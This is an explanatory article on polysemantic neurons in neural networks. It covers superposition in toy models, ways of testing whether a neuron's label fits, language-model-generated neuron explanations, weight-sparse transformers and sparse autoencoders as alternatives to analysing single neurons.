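# Polysemantic neurons and the advice not to interpret neurons one at a time

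## What polysemantic neurons are and why networks have them

A polysemantic neuron is a neuron in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in a well-studied image classifier, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single thing. The simplest way to explain a network would be to write down what each neuron stands for and then follow the connections between neurons. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't stand for any one thing, so interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, commonly warn against explaining a model one neuron at a time.

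According to the short history in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Hinton discussed the possibility of polysemantic neurons in 1981, and Nguyen and colleagues showed an example in the supplement to a 2016 paper. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article about what the parts of an image classifier respond to, then helped make the idea widely known.

### Neurons, features and directions

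A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and a neuron is one entry in that list.

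Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and process it in a stack of blocks. Each block contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinearity to every coordinate, and projects the result back down. The neurons of a language model are the coordinates of the longer vector just after the nonlinearity.

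A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in French. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have no concept for. They settled loosely on the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

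A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, for instance 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on the rest. Much interpretability work assumes that features correspond to directions, so that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If the assumption holds, a monosemantic neuron occurs when a feature's direction happens to coincide with that neuron.

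### The warning in its first form

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the weights between them. They found the cat-and-car neuron, which is unit 55 of layer 4e. To check whether it detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

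They worried about such neurons because the weights between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight joining them stands for 25 connections between meanings. A positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron might help the network recognise vehicles, pets, or both, and we can't tell which from the weight alone. The ambiguity multiplies with each layer of such neurons we trace an algorithm through.

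Later readers often forget the context of this warning. In the same essay, Olah and colleagues reported that after thousands of hours of study they believed the typical neuron was understandable, though in some cases another direction was better to study. Their main example was a family of curve detectors, which they examined in seven ways. They considered polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to understanding a network that was otherwise surprisingly easy to interpret. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare in large language models.

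A circuit in InceptionV1 gave a hint about why networks have polysemantic neurons. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues concluded that this mixing was not due to an inability to separate cars from dogs, since the network had a pure car neuron one layer earlier. They called the arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

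A network can represent more features than it has neurons because the features' directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network spreads its car feature evenly over 100 dog neurons. For the car direction to have length 1, each neuron must carry a weight of 0.1. A picture that activates one of the dog neurons at full strength then registers as only 0.1 on the car direction, while a picture of a car registers as 1. The car direction is therefore nearly perpendicular to every dog neuron. A space with n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones that fit grows exponentially with n.

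### How superposition works

Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to show superposition forming. It receives a list x of n features, squeezes it into a hidden layer of only m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reproduce the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that the model gives to feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. In the artificial training data each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

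L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For a single feature the output works out as

x′ᵢ = ReLU( |Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

Here |Wᵢ|² xᵢ is the signal, and the sum is interference, the amount that other active features add because their directions are not perpendicular to Wᵢ. Without the ReLU, the model stores only the m most important features, because storing more would add more error through interference than it would remove. The ReLU reduces this error by turning negative interference on an inactive feature into zero, the correct output. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks the real signals a little. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are active at once, which happens less often when features are sparser.

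Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, worked through the smallest case, in which one number must hold two features that are each either on or off. If the model stores the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, then ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both are on, where h is zero and the model misses both. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected error is 2p². Reserving the number for f₁ and always guessing zero for f₂ gives an expected error of p, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. For features that are on 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

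The trained models behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

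The pentagon is worth working through. Take five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, with feature 1 on the horizontal axis. The dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two vectors further apart is cos 144° = −0.81. When feature 1 alone is fully active, the model's five readouts before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU deletes the negative values, and the two false readings of 0.31 remain. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would also cut the true reading to 0.69. The trained models compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors to make up for it. The two coordinates of the hidden layer are:

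h₁ = x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

h₂ = 0.95x₂ + 0.59x₃ − 0.59x₄ − 0.95x₅

All five features affect h₁, so you can't tell from its value alone which one is active. A value of 0.31 might come from feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or from feature 1 at about a third of full strength. If only one feature is active at a time, the angle of the point (h₁, h₂) identifies the feature, and the point's distance from the origin gives the feature's strength. Features 2 and 5 active together at full strength still cause an error, because they produce the point (0.62, 0), which feature 1 also produces at strength 0.62. But if each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs.

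However, h₁ should not be called a neuron, because this hidden layer applies no nonlinearity to its coordinates. Rotating all five vectors by the same angle leaves every output unchanged. (For a rotation O, the product (OW)ᵀ(OW) is just WᵀW.) There is therefore no reason for a feature to lie along either axis. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis. The same is true of the vectors that run from block to block in a transformer. MLP layers do have a privileged basis, because they apply their nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, so there is some reason for features to line up with neurons. Finding that a coordinate mixes several features is informative only in a layer with a privileged basis.

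For that reason they also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), using ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons both appeared, often in the same network. The table shows the best of a thousand training runs at each level of sparsity.

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Monosemantic neurons | Polysemantic neurons | Features stored |
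|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, two neurons hold three features: one feature activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the last row, every feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The most important features are the last to lose their dedicated neurons.

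Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this version, which is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task and the model learns to bypass it when it can. So they trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, a task that requires the nonlinearity. The neurons again shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser. Many of these neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, so it looks monosemantic to anyone who inspects only those activations. Researchers had already found neurons like this in language models.

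Several outside groups, including researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the main results. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses a somewhat different toy model and gives a similar account of when features share dimensions. In all of this work, the experimenters chose the networks' features themselves. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks, and they were more confident in the existence of superposition than in the pentagons.

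### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes a neuron respond. One possible explanation is superposition, a claim about how many features a layer holds and how their directions overlap. People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

The simplest case of polysemanticity without superposition needs two features and two neurons. If each feature starts with its own neuron and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, with weights of about 0.71 in size. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined by the directions of features, without reference to neurons. In practice, an analyst can separate the features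 in a rotated layer by choosing new axes, no more numerous than its neurons. No rotation can do this for the pentagon, because it has five features and only two axes. Getting one unit per feature there takes more units than the layer has neurons, and analysts use a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, to find them.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity when they tried to train language models without superposition. They pushed the activations to be sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This necessarily eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single neuron shows why. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. The neuron either fires or doesn't. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which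 is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters it has to spread its guess over three tokens, for a loss of ln 3 each time, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because a yes-or-no signal carries the most information when it splits the cases evenly. From this and from their experiments, Bricken and colleagues concluded that training on cross-entropy will generally favor neurons that represent several features over neurons that represent one, and they gave up on designing monosemantic language models. The result in this example depends on the tokens being equally frequent. If A made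 up 70% of cases and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone would give a lower loss (0.33) than a neuron for A and B (0.44).

Chance can also make neurons polysemantic, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. The weights start out random, so one neuron happens to be slightly more correlated with dogs than the rest. Training amplifies that lead, and if something also pushes the activations to be sparse, it ends up as the only neuron representing dogs. Sometimes the same neuron also starts out most correlated with airplanes, and it may end up representing both.

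The expected number of neurons that become polysemantic by chance can be estimated by counting collisions between features. With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair shares a leading neuron with probability 1/m. About half of these collisions survive, those where the two features pull the neuron in opposite directions, so that a later ReLU can separate them. That leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report from the same project, found counts close to this formula in a toy model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. Getting rid of them by adding neurons would take on the order of n² neurons. The report proposes a less demanding remedy, so far untested, which is to copy the neuron, halve the outgoing weights,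 add a little noise, and train a bit longer in the hope that the copies diverge.

How often this happens in practice is less certain. In the toy model, two features never occur together, and one reader of the report predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if they sometimes did. The authors agreed that this assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The model also relies on an explicit activation penalty for sparsity. Ordinary training seldom includes one, although the 2024 paper found that noise in the neurons can also produce sparsity.

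Some polysemanticity may come from how researchers count meanings. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks has two meanings by most measures, even though the inputs that activate it all contain the same word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) presents this as a confound that earlier studies of MLP neurons had not checked for.

Nobody has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues lists the question as open. They add that polysemantic responses alone cannot settle it, since a neuron that fires for dogs and airplanes looks the same whether the layer had no spare capacity or a thousand idle neurons.

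## How to test a claim about what one neuron does

The quickest way to label a neuron is to run the model over a large collection of text and look for a common theme in the passages where the neuron fires most strongly. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, described this method in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* in December 2022. He wrote that a clear pattern in the passages is "(weak!) evidence" that the neuron detects that pattern. He also doubted that neurons correspond to features in general, and thought the claim was mostly true of InceptionV1 and at best slightly true of transformers.

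Nanda's warning was about trusting quick labels, and he still encouraged people to study individual neurons. At the end of the same month he announced a series of open problems. Its post on superposition, *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, invites readers to look for truly monosemantic neurons. It also suggests taking a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer language model and working out how the model distinguishes that neuron's features. His reading list from October 2022, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, calls a study of individual curve-detecting neurons "a gold standard". By the second version of the list (2024), he was less keen on labelling neurons, because sparse autoencoders had arrived and he found their learned features easier to interpret.

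A neuron's label can be wrong in several ways, and each check below catches a different error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in recent work have called for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and the checks also help meet that demand. The claim "This neuron is about legal text" is hard to falsify until somebody specifies when the neuron should fire and what should change if we remove it.

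### Does the label fit what the neuron responds to?

Take an invented neuron. It fires on 10,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a test corpus, and its 20 strongest firings are all on legal text, so an analyst labels it "legal text". The analyst should then sample firings from the whole range of activation. Suppose the sample gives these results:

| | Firings | On legal text | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
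| Strongest tenth | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 5 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 1,800 (20%) | 1 |
| All firings | 10,000 | 2,700 (27%) | 1.4 |

Most of the neuron's firings have nothing to do with law, but the top 20 didn't show this. Sampling the whole range shows when a label fits only the strongest firings. A neuron with one strong feature and several weak ones, like those Elhage and colleagues found in their absolute-value network, would produce a table like this.

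The analyst should also repeat the exercise on a different dataset. If the second corpus contained no legal text, the strongest firings would all come from whatever else activates the neuron, and the analyst might give it another label with equal confidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something like this in BERT, an early transformer from Google. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they collected the top examples for the same unit from several datasets. The examples from each dataset shared a clear theme, but the theme differed between datasets. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the fact that common corpora cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Linear combinations of activations produced the same illusion, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't avoid it.

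This result may not fully apply to MLP neurons. As Nanda points out in his 2024 list, the BERT units were coordinates of the vector that runs between blocks, where features have little reason to line up with coordinates. In his explanation, the top examples show whichever features lie closest to the coordinate, and different datasets contain different features. The illusion may be weaker in MLP neurons because they have a privileged basis, but his explanation doesn't rule it out there.

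*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) includes a minimal version of this check. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a training corpus assembled from many smaller datasets. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two of those datasets. According to the paper, the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text. The paper leaves weaker activations to future work.

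Once the analyst has a fair sample, two percentages summarise how well the label fits. The first is specificity, which interpretability researchers often define as the share of the neuron's firings on which the concept is present. Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else. A low specificity means the neuron also responds to things the label leaves out. The concept is present on 2,700 of the invented neuron's 10,000 firings, so its specificity is 27%.

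That figure counts a faint firing as much as a strong one. A neuron's contribution to the rest of the model grows with its activation, so it is often more informative to weight each firing by its strength. If legal and other firings have the same mean activation within each row of the table, the calculation is

(900 × 5 + 1,800 × 1) / (1,000 × 5 + 9,000 × 1) = 6,300 / 14,000 = 45%

The right number depends on the purpose. Nanda treats monosemanticity as a matter of degree and says he would probably still call a neuron monosemantic if it fires very strongly for one feature and a bit for many others. The invented neuron does not meet even this looser standard, because more than half of its total activation comes from other text.

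Sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the neuron fires. Low sensitivity suggests that the label is too broad. Suppose the corpus contains 5,000 legal tokens and the neuron fires on 2,700 of them. Its sensitivity is 54%, perhaps because it responds to contracts but not to court opinions. Anyone who used this neuron alone to detect legal text would miss nearly half of it and get 7,300 false alarms.

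The label still gives some information. Legal tokens make up 0.5% of the corpus but 27% of the neuron's firings, so a token that makes the neuron fire is 54 times as likely to be legal text as a token picked at random.

### Does the neuron affect the output in the way the label implies?

A neuron can track a concept perfectly even if the model doesn't use that neuron. To find out whether the model uses it, we have to look at how the neuron affects the model's predictions.

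The cheapest method is to calculate the neuron's direct effect on each possible next token. When a neuron fires with activation a, it adds a times a fixed vector w to the vector that runs between blocks. The model's last step takes the dot product of that vector with a vector u for each token in its vocabulary, which gives the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. If we hold the model's normalisation step constant, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of token t is

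a (w · uₜ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Nanda recommends looking at the difference between the logits of two plausible tokens, such as "he" and "she". For the invented neuron, we might check whether it raises the logit of "plaintiff" relative to that of "patient". If it mainly raises the logit of the closing bracket instead, "legal text" describes when the neuron fires but not its function, which may have to do with how lawyers cite cases.

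This calculation leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers, so it works best for neurons near the end of the model. Ablation includes those indirect effects. The analyst removes the neuron's activation, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the label is right, predictions should get worse mostly on text where the concept is present, so it's important to measure the change on other text too.

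The result of removing a neuron's activation can depend on how it is removed. The standard way is to set it to zero. But if the activation always lies between 100 and 102, the model may be relying on it as a constant, and setting it to zero will then break the model regardless of what the neuron detects. Replacing the activation with its average avoids that problem, though the average may be a value that never occurs in practice. A third option is to replace it with the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

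An ablation that has little or no effect is also hard to interpret, because the neuron may matter in the intact model but later parts sometimes compensate when it is removed. Researchers first noticed this self-repair in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Nanda's 2024 list describes later work that found it across the whole range of training text, and even in models trained without dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), which might have explained it. Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the sum of all components' outputs, so when one output disappears, the others can count for more. This explains up to 30% of the self-repair in extreme cases.

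### Neurons that pass

The best-tested neurons are still the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues studied a family of them in an early layer, mixed3b, where each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. They offered seven lines of evidence and recommended using the same kinds of evidence to test other features.

Four of these concern the neurons' responses. Feature visualization adds only what makes a neuron fire more, and it produced curves, which establishes that curves cause the firing. Among ordinary photographs, the neurons fired most strongly on curves at the expected angle and moderately on less perfect or slightly rotated curves, so the label also fits their moderate responses. Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves with varied angles, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near their expected angle, and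 did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Finally, when the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one detector stopped firing as the next in the family started, and together the detectors covered the full circle of angles.

The other three lines of evidence come from the weights. The weights leading into a curve detector show how it finds a curve from smaller curves and lines. Later neurons that use the detectors respond to curved shapes, such as circles and spirals. Finally, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original.

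Even with seven lines of evidence, they did not claim to have ruled out every other cause of firing. They concluded that any other cause must be rare or produce weaker activations, which is much more than the evidence for the legal-text label could support. Many smaller weights remained unexplained.

Not all of these methods carry over to language models, as Nanda warned when he recommended the study. Feature visualization relies on small changes to the input, but text is made of separate tokens, and attempts to optimise it in the same way have not worked well. Rotating the input also has no obvious equivalent for text. Researchers can still test a neuron on artificial examples and study its weights.

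Some neurons in language models seem to have a single meaning. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) using sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron carries most of the information that the probe can find. The information is spread across neurons if accuracy keeps rising as k grows.

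According to Nanda's summary, the researchers found monosemantic neurons for the language of a text, including one for French. But the models seemed to recognise compound expressions, such as "social security", through many polysemantic neurons at once. So an analyst can reasonably study a single neuron for some features and not for others, even in the same kind of model. A probe's accuracy reflects both specificity and sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. Showing that requires an intervention such as ablation.

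### Labels written by language models

Nobody can apply all these checks by hand to hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and proposed an explanation, then used it to predict the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

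Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of those high scorers. For sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. For specificity, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. Sensitivity averaged 64% and specificity 50%. They call these precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction that the neuron will fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

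These figures make the labels look somewhat worse than they are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. The example of the invented neuron showed how much that can lower specificity. The labels also did far better than chance. Their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But these were the best labels in the set, and half of what activated the neurons still did not fit them.

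Such labels could look so good because each score was based on only ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the score can reflect this error only if one of the random passages contains that year. If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%.

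Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their labels implied. In one test, the model completes the sentence "The year after Y is" for some year Y. The experimenter replaces the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from the same sentence about a different year, and checks whether the answer changes to match. The researchers found no evidence that the labelled neurons mediate the concepts in this way. A neuron that supplied a tenth of the information about the year would probably fail this test, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that the model stores the concept in that neuron, but weaker evidence against the neuron playing any part.

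Using several neurons helped, but the labels did little to identify which neurons to combine. A linear probe on the 16 neurons whose labels best matched a concept reached an F1 score of 0.73, while a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

One response to low specificity is to give each neuron several labels. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does this for GPT-2 Small by grouping a neuron's top examples by behaviour, so that a person or a language model can label each group separately. It compares examples using the model's own weights and internal representations, so the groups don't depend on an outside system's measure of similarity.

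*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a series of language-model agents. One agent drafts a broad explanation from passages that strongly activate the neuron, a second splits it into single conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. A fourth rewrites the explanation for each group up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations. In selected layers of three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this produced an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron. The rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.45 to 0.51 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

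Liu and colleagues measured the gain against their own system without the rewriting step, and both versions had the same number of labels per neuron. The comparison therefore shows that rewriting helps, but not how much several labels improve on one. They compared the system with an existing single-label method only by setting examples side by side. They also studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than a typical neuron.

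The number of meanings reported for a neuron may also be too high or too low. One Llama neuron received six explanations, all about computer code. For another, the single-label method had listed Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, all American university towns, and had noted that a university often appeared nearby. NeuronScope gave this neuron three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of populated places anywhere. These overlap so much that the single label "university towns" might be better, though it would still have to pass the checks. Other counts may be too low because NeuronScope starts from the strongest activations and can miss whatever a neuron responds to only weakly.

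## When to replace neurons with learned features

Researchers can act on the warning by giving a polysemantic neuron several labels, or they can stop using the neuron as the unit of analysis. Bricken and colleagues list three strategies from *Toy Models of Superposition*: train a network that has no superposition, decompose the activations of an ordinary network after training, or combine the two. Researchers hoped that training without superposition would make neurons readable. Most of the effort has gone into decomposition, which replaces neurons with learned features.

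### Networks built for readable neurons

Anthropic researchers made an early attempt in 2022 with softmax linear units (SoLU), a replacement for the usual nonlinearity in MLP layers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share in a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

If four SoLU neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 1, every output is 0.25. A neuron whose input is much larger than the others keeps most of its value, while neurons with similar inputs suppress one another, so a feature loses strength when the network spreads it over many neurons. In one-layer SoLU models, the researchers found neurons for hexadecimal numbers, for text in capitals and for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They also warned that SoLU might make some features easier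 to read by hiding others.

Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models without superposition. They had expected these models to predict much worse, and would have accepted that for the sake of research. They gave up on the approach because cross-entropy loss can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition, as the earlier example of a single neuron showed. But that argument depends on the loss function. A model trained on squared error, as sparse autoencoders are, may do just as well with monosemantic units.

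In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in a feature that is spread over many coordinates.

To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

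The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron activates positively for either kind of opening mark, and a "quote type classifier" neuron activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Removing only the few units in each circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

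Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve on both, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. Some polysemanticity also remains, since in the harder tasks concepts were spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

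It is also unclear how far the small circuits can be trusted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and a 2026 critique is titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites the critique but makes a more hopeful claim about single weights.

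For now, the method is mostly useful to people who can choose which model to study. However, Gao and colleagues have trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. They call this work preliminary.

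### How a sparse autoencoder works

Someone who wants to understand an existing model has to decompose it after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a layer's activation vector x. Its encoder computes how active each learned feature is:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

Each row of the matrix Wₑ looks for one feature, and the bias bₑ sets how much evidence the feature needs before it fires. There are usually many more rows than neurons. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

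x̂ = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of learned feature i, a vector of length 1, and b_d is a constant that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

averaged over a large sample of activations. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activation at a price of λ. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve its penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

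In the toy model's pentagon, the penalty favors the feature that is actually active over a combination of others. When feature 1 is fully active, the layer's two coordinates are (1, 0). An SAE with the five pentagon directions can rebuild this point exactly from feature 1 at strength 1, or from features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty is λ for feature 1 alone and 3.24λ for the pair.

An encoder can find the sparser answer if each of its rows is 1.45 times a feature's direction and each bias is −0.45. At the point (1, 0), the encoder's output for feature 1 is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The outputs for its two neighbours are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to 0. Only feature 1 is active, even though the two coordinates mix all five features. The encoder is less accurate for weaker signals. If feature 1 is at half strength, its output is 0.28 instead of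 0.5.

Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful methods of sparse dictionary learning, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model can plausibly use the features an SAE finds.

Learned features don't come with labels, so an analyst still has to propose a label for each one and test it with the same checks used for neurons.

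### Learned features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, then trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion samples of that layer's activations. Their main run had 4,096 learned features. They set aside 460 that never or almost never fired.

In one of several comparisons between these features and the neurons, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

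Anthropic's Claude model also wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%. This is a useful check because the SAE was not trained on the effects of its features on the output.

To measure how much of the layer the features capture, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

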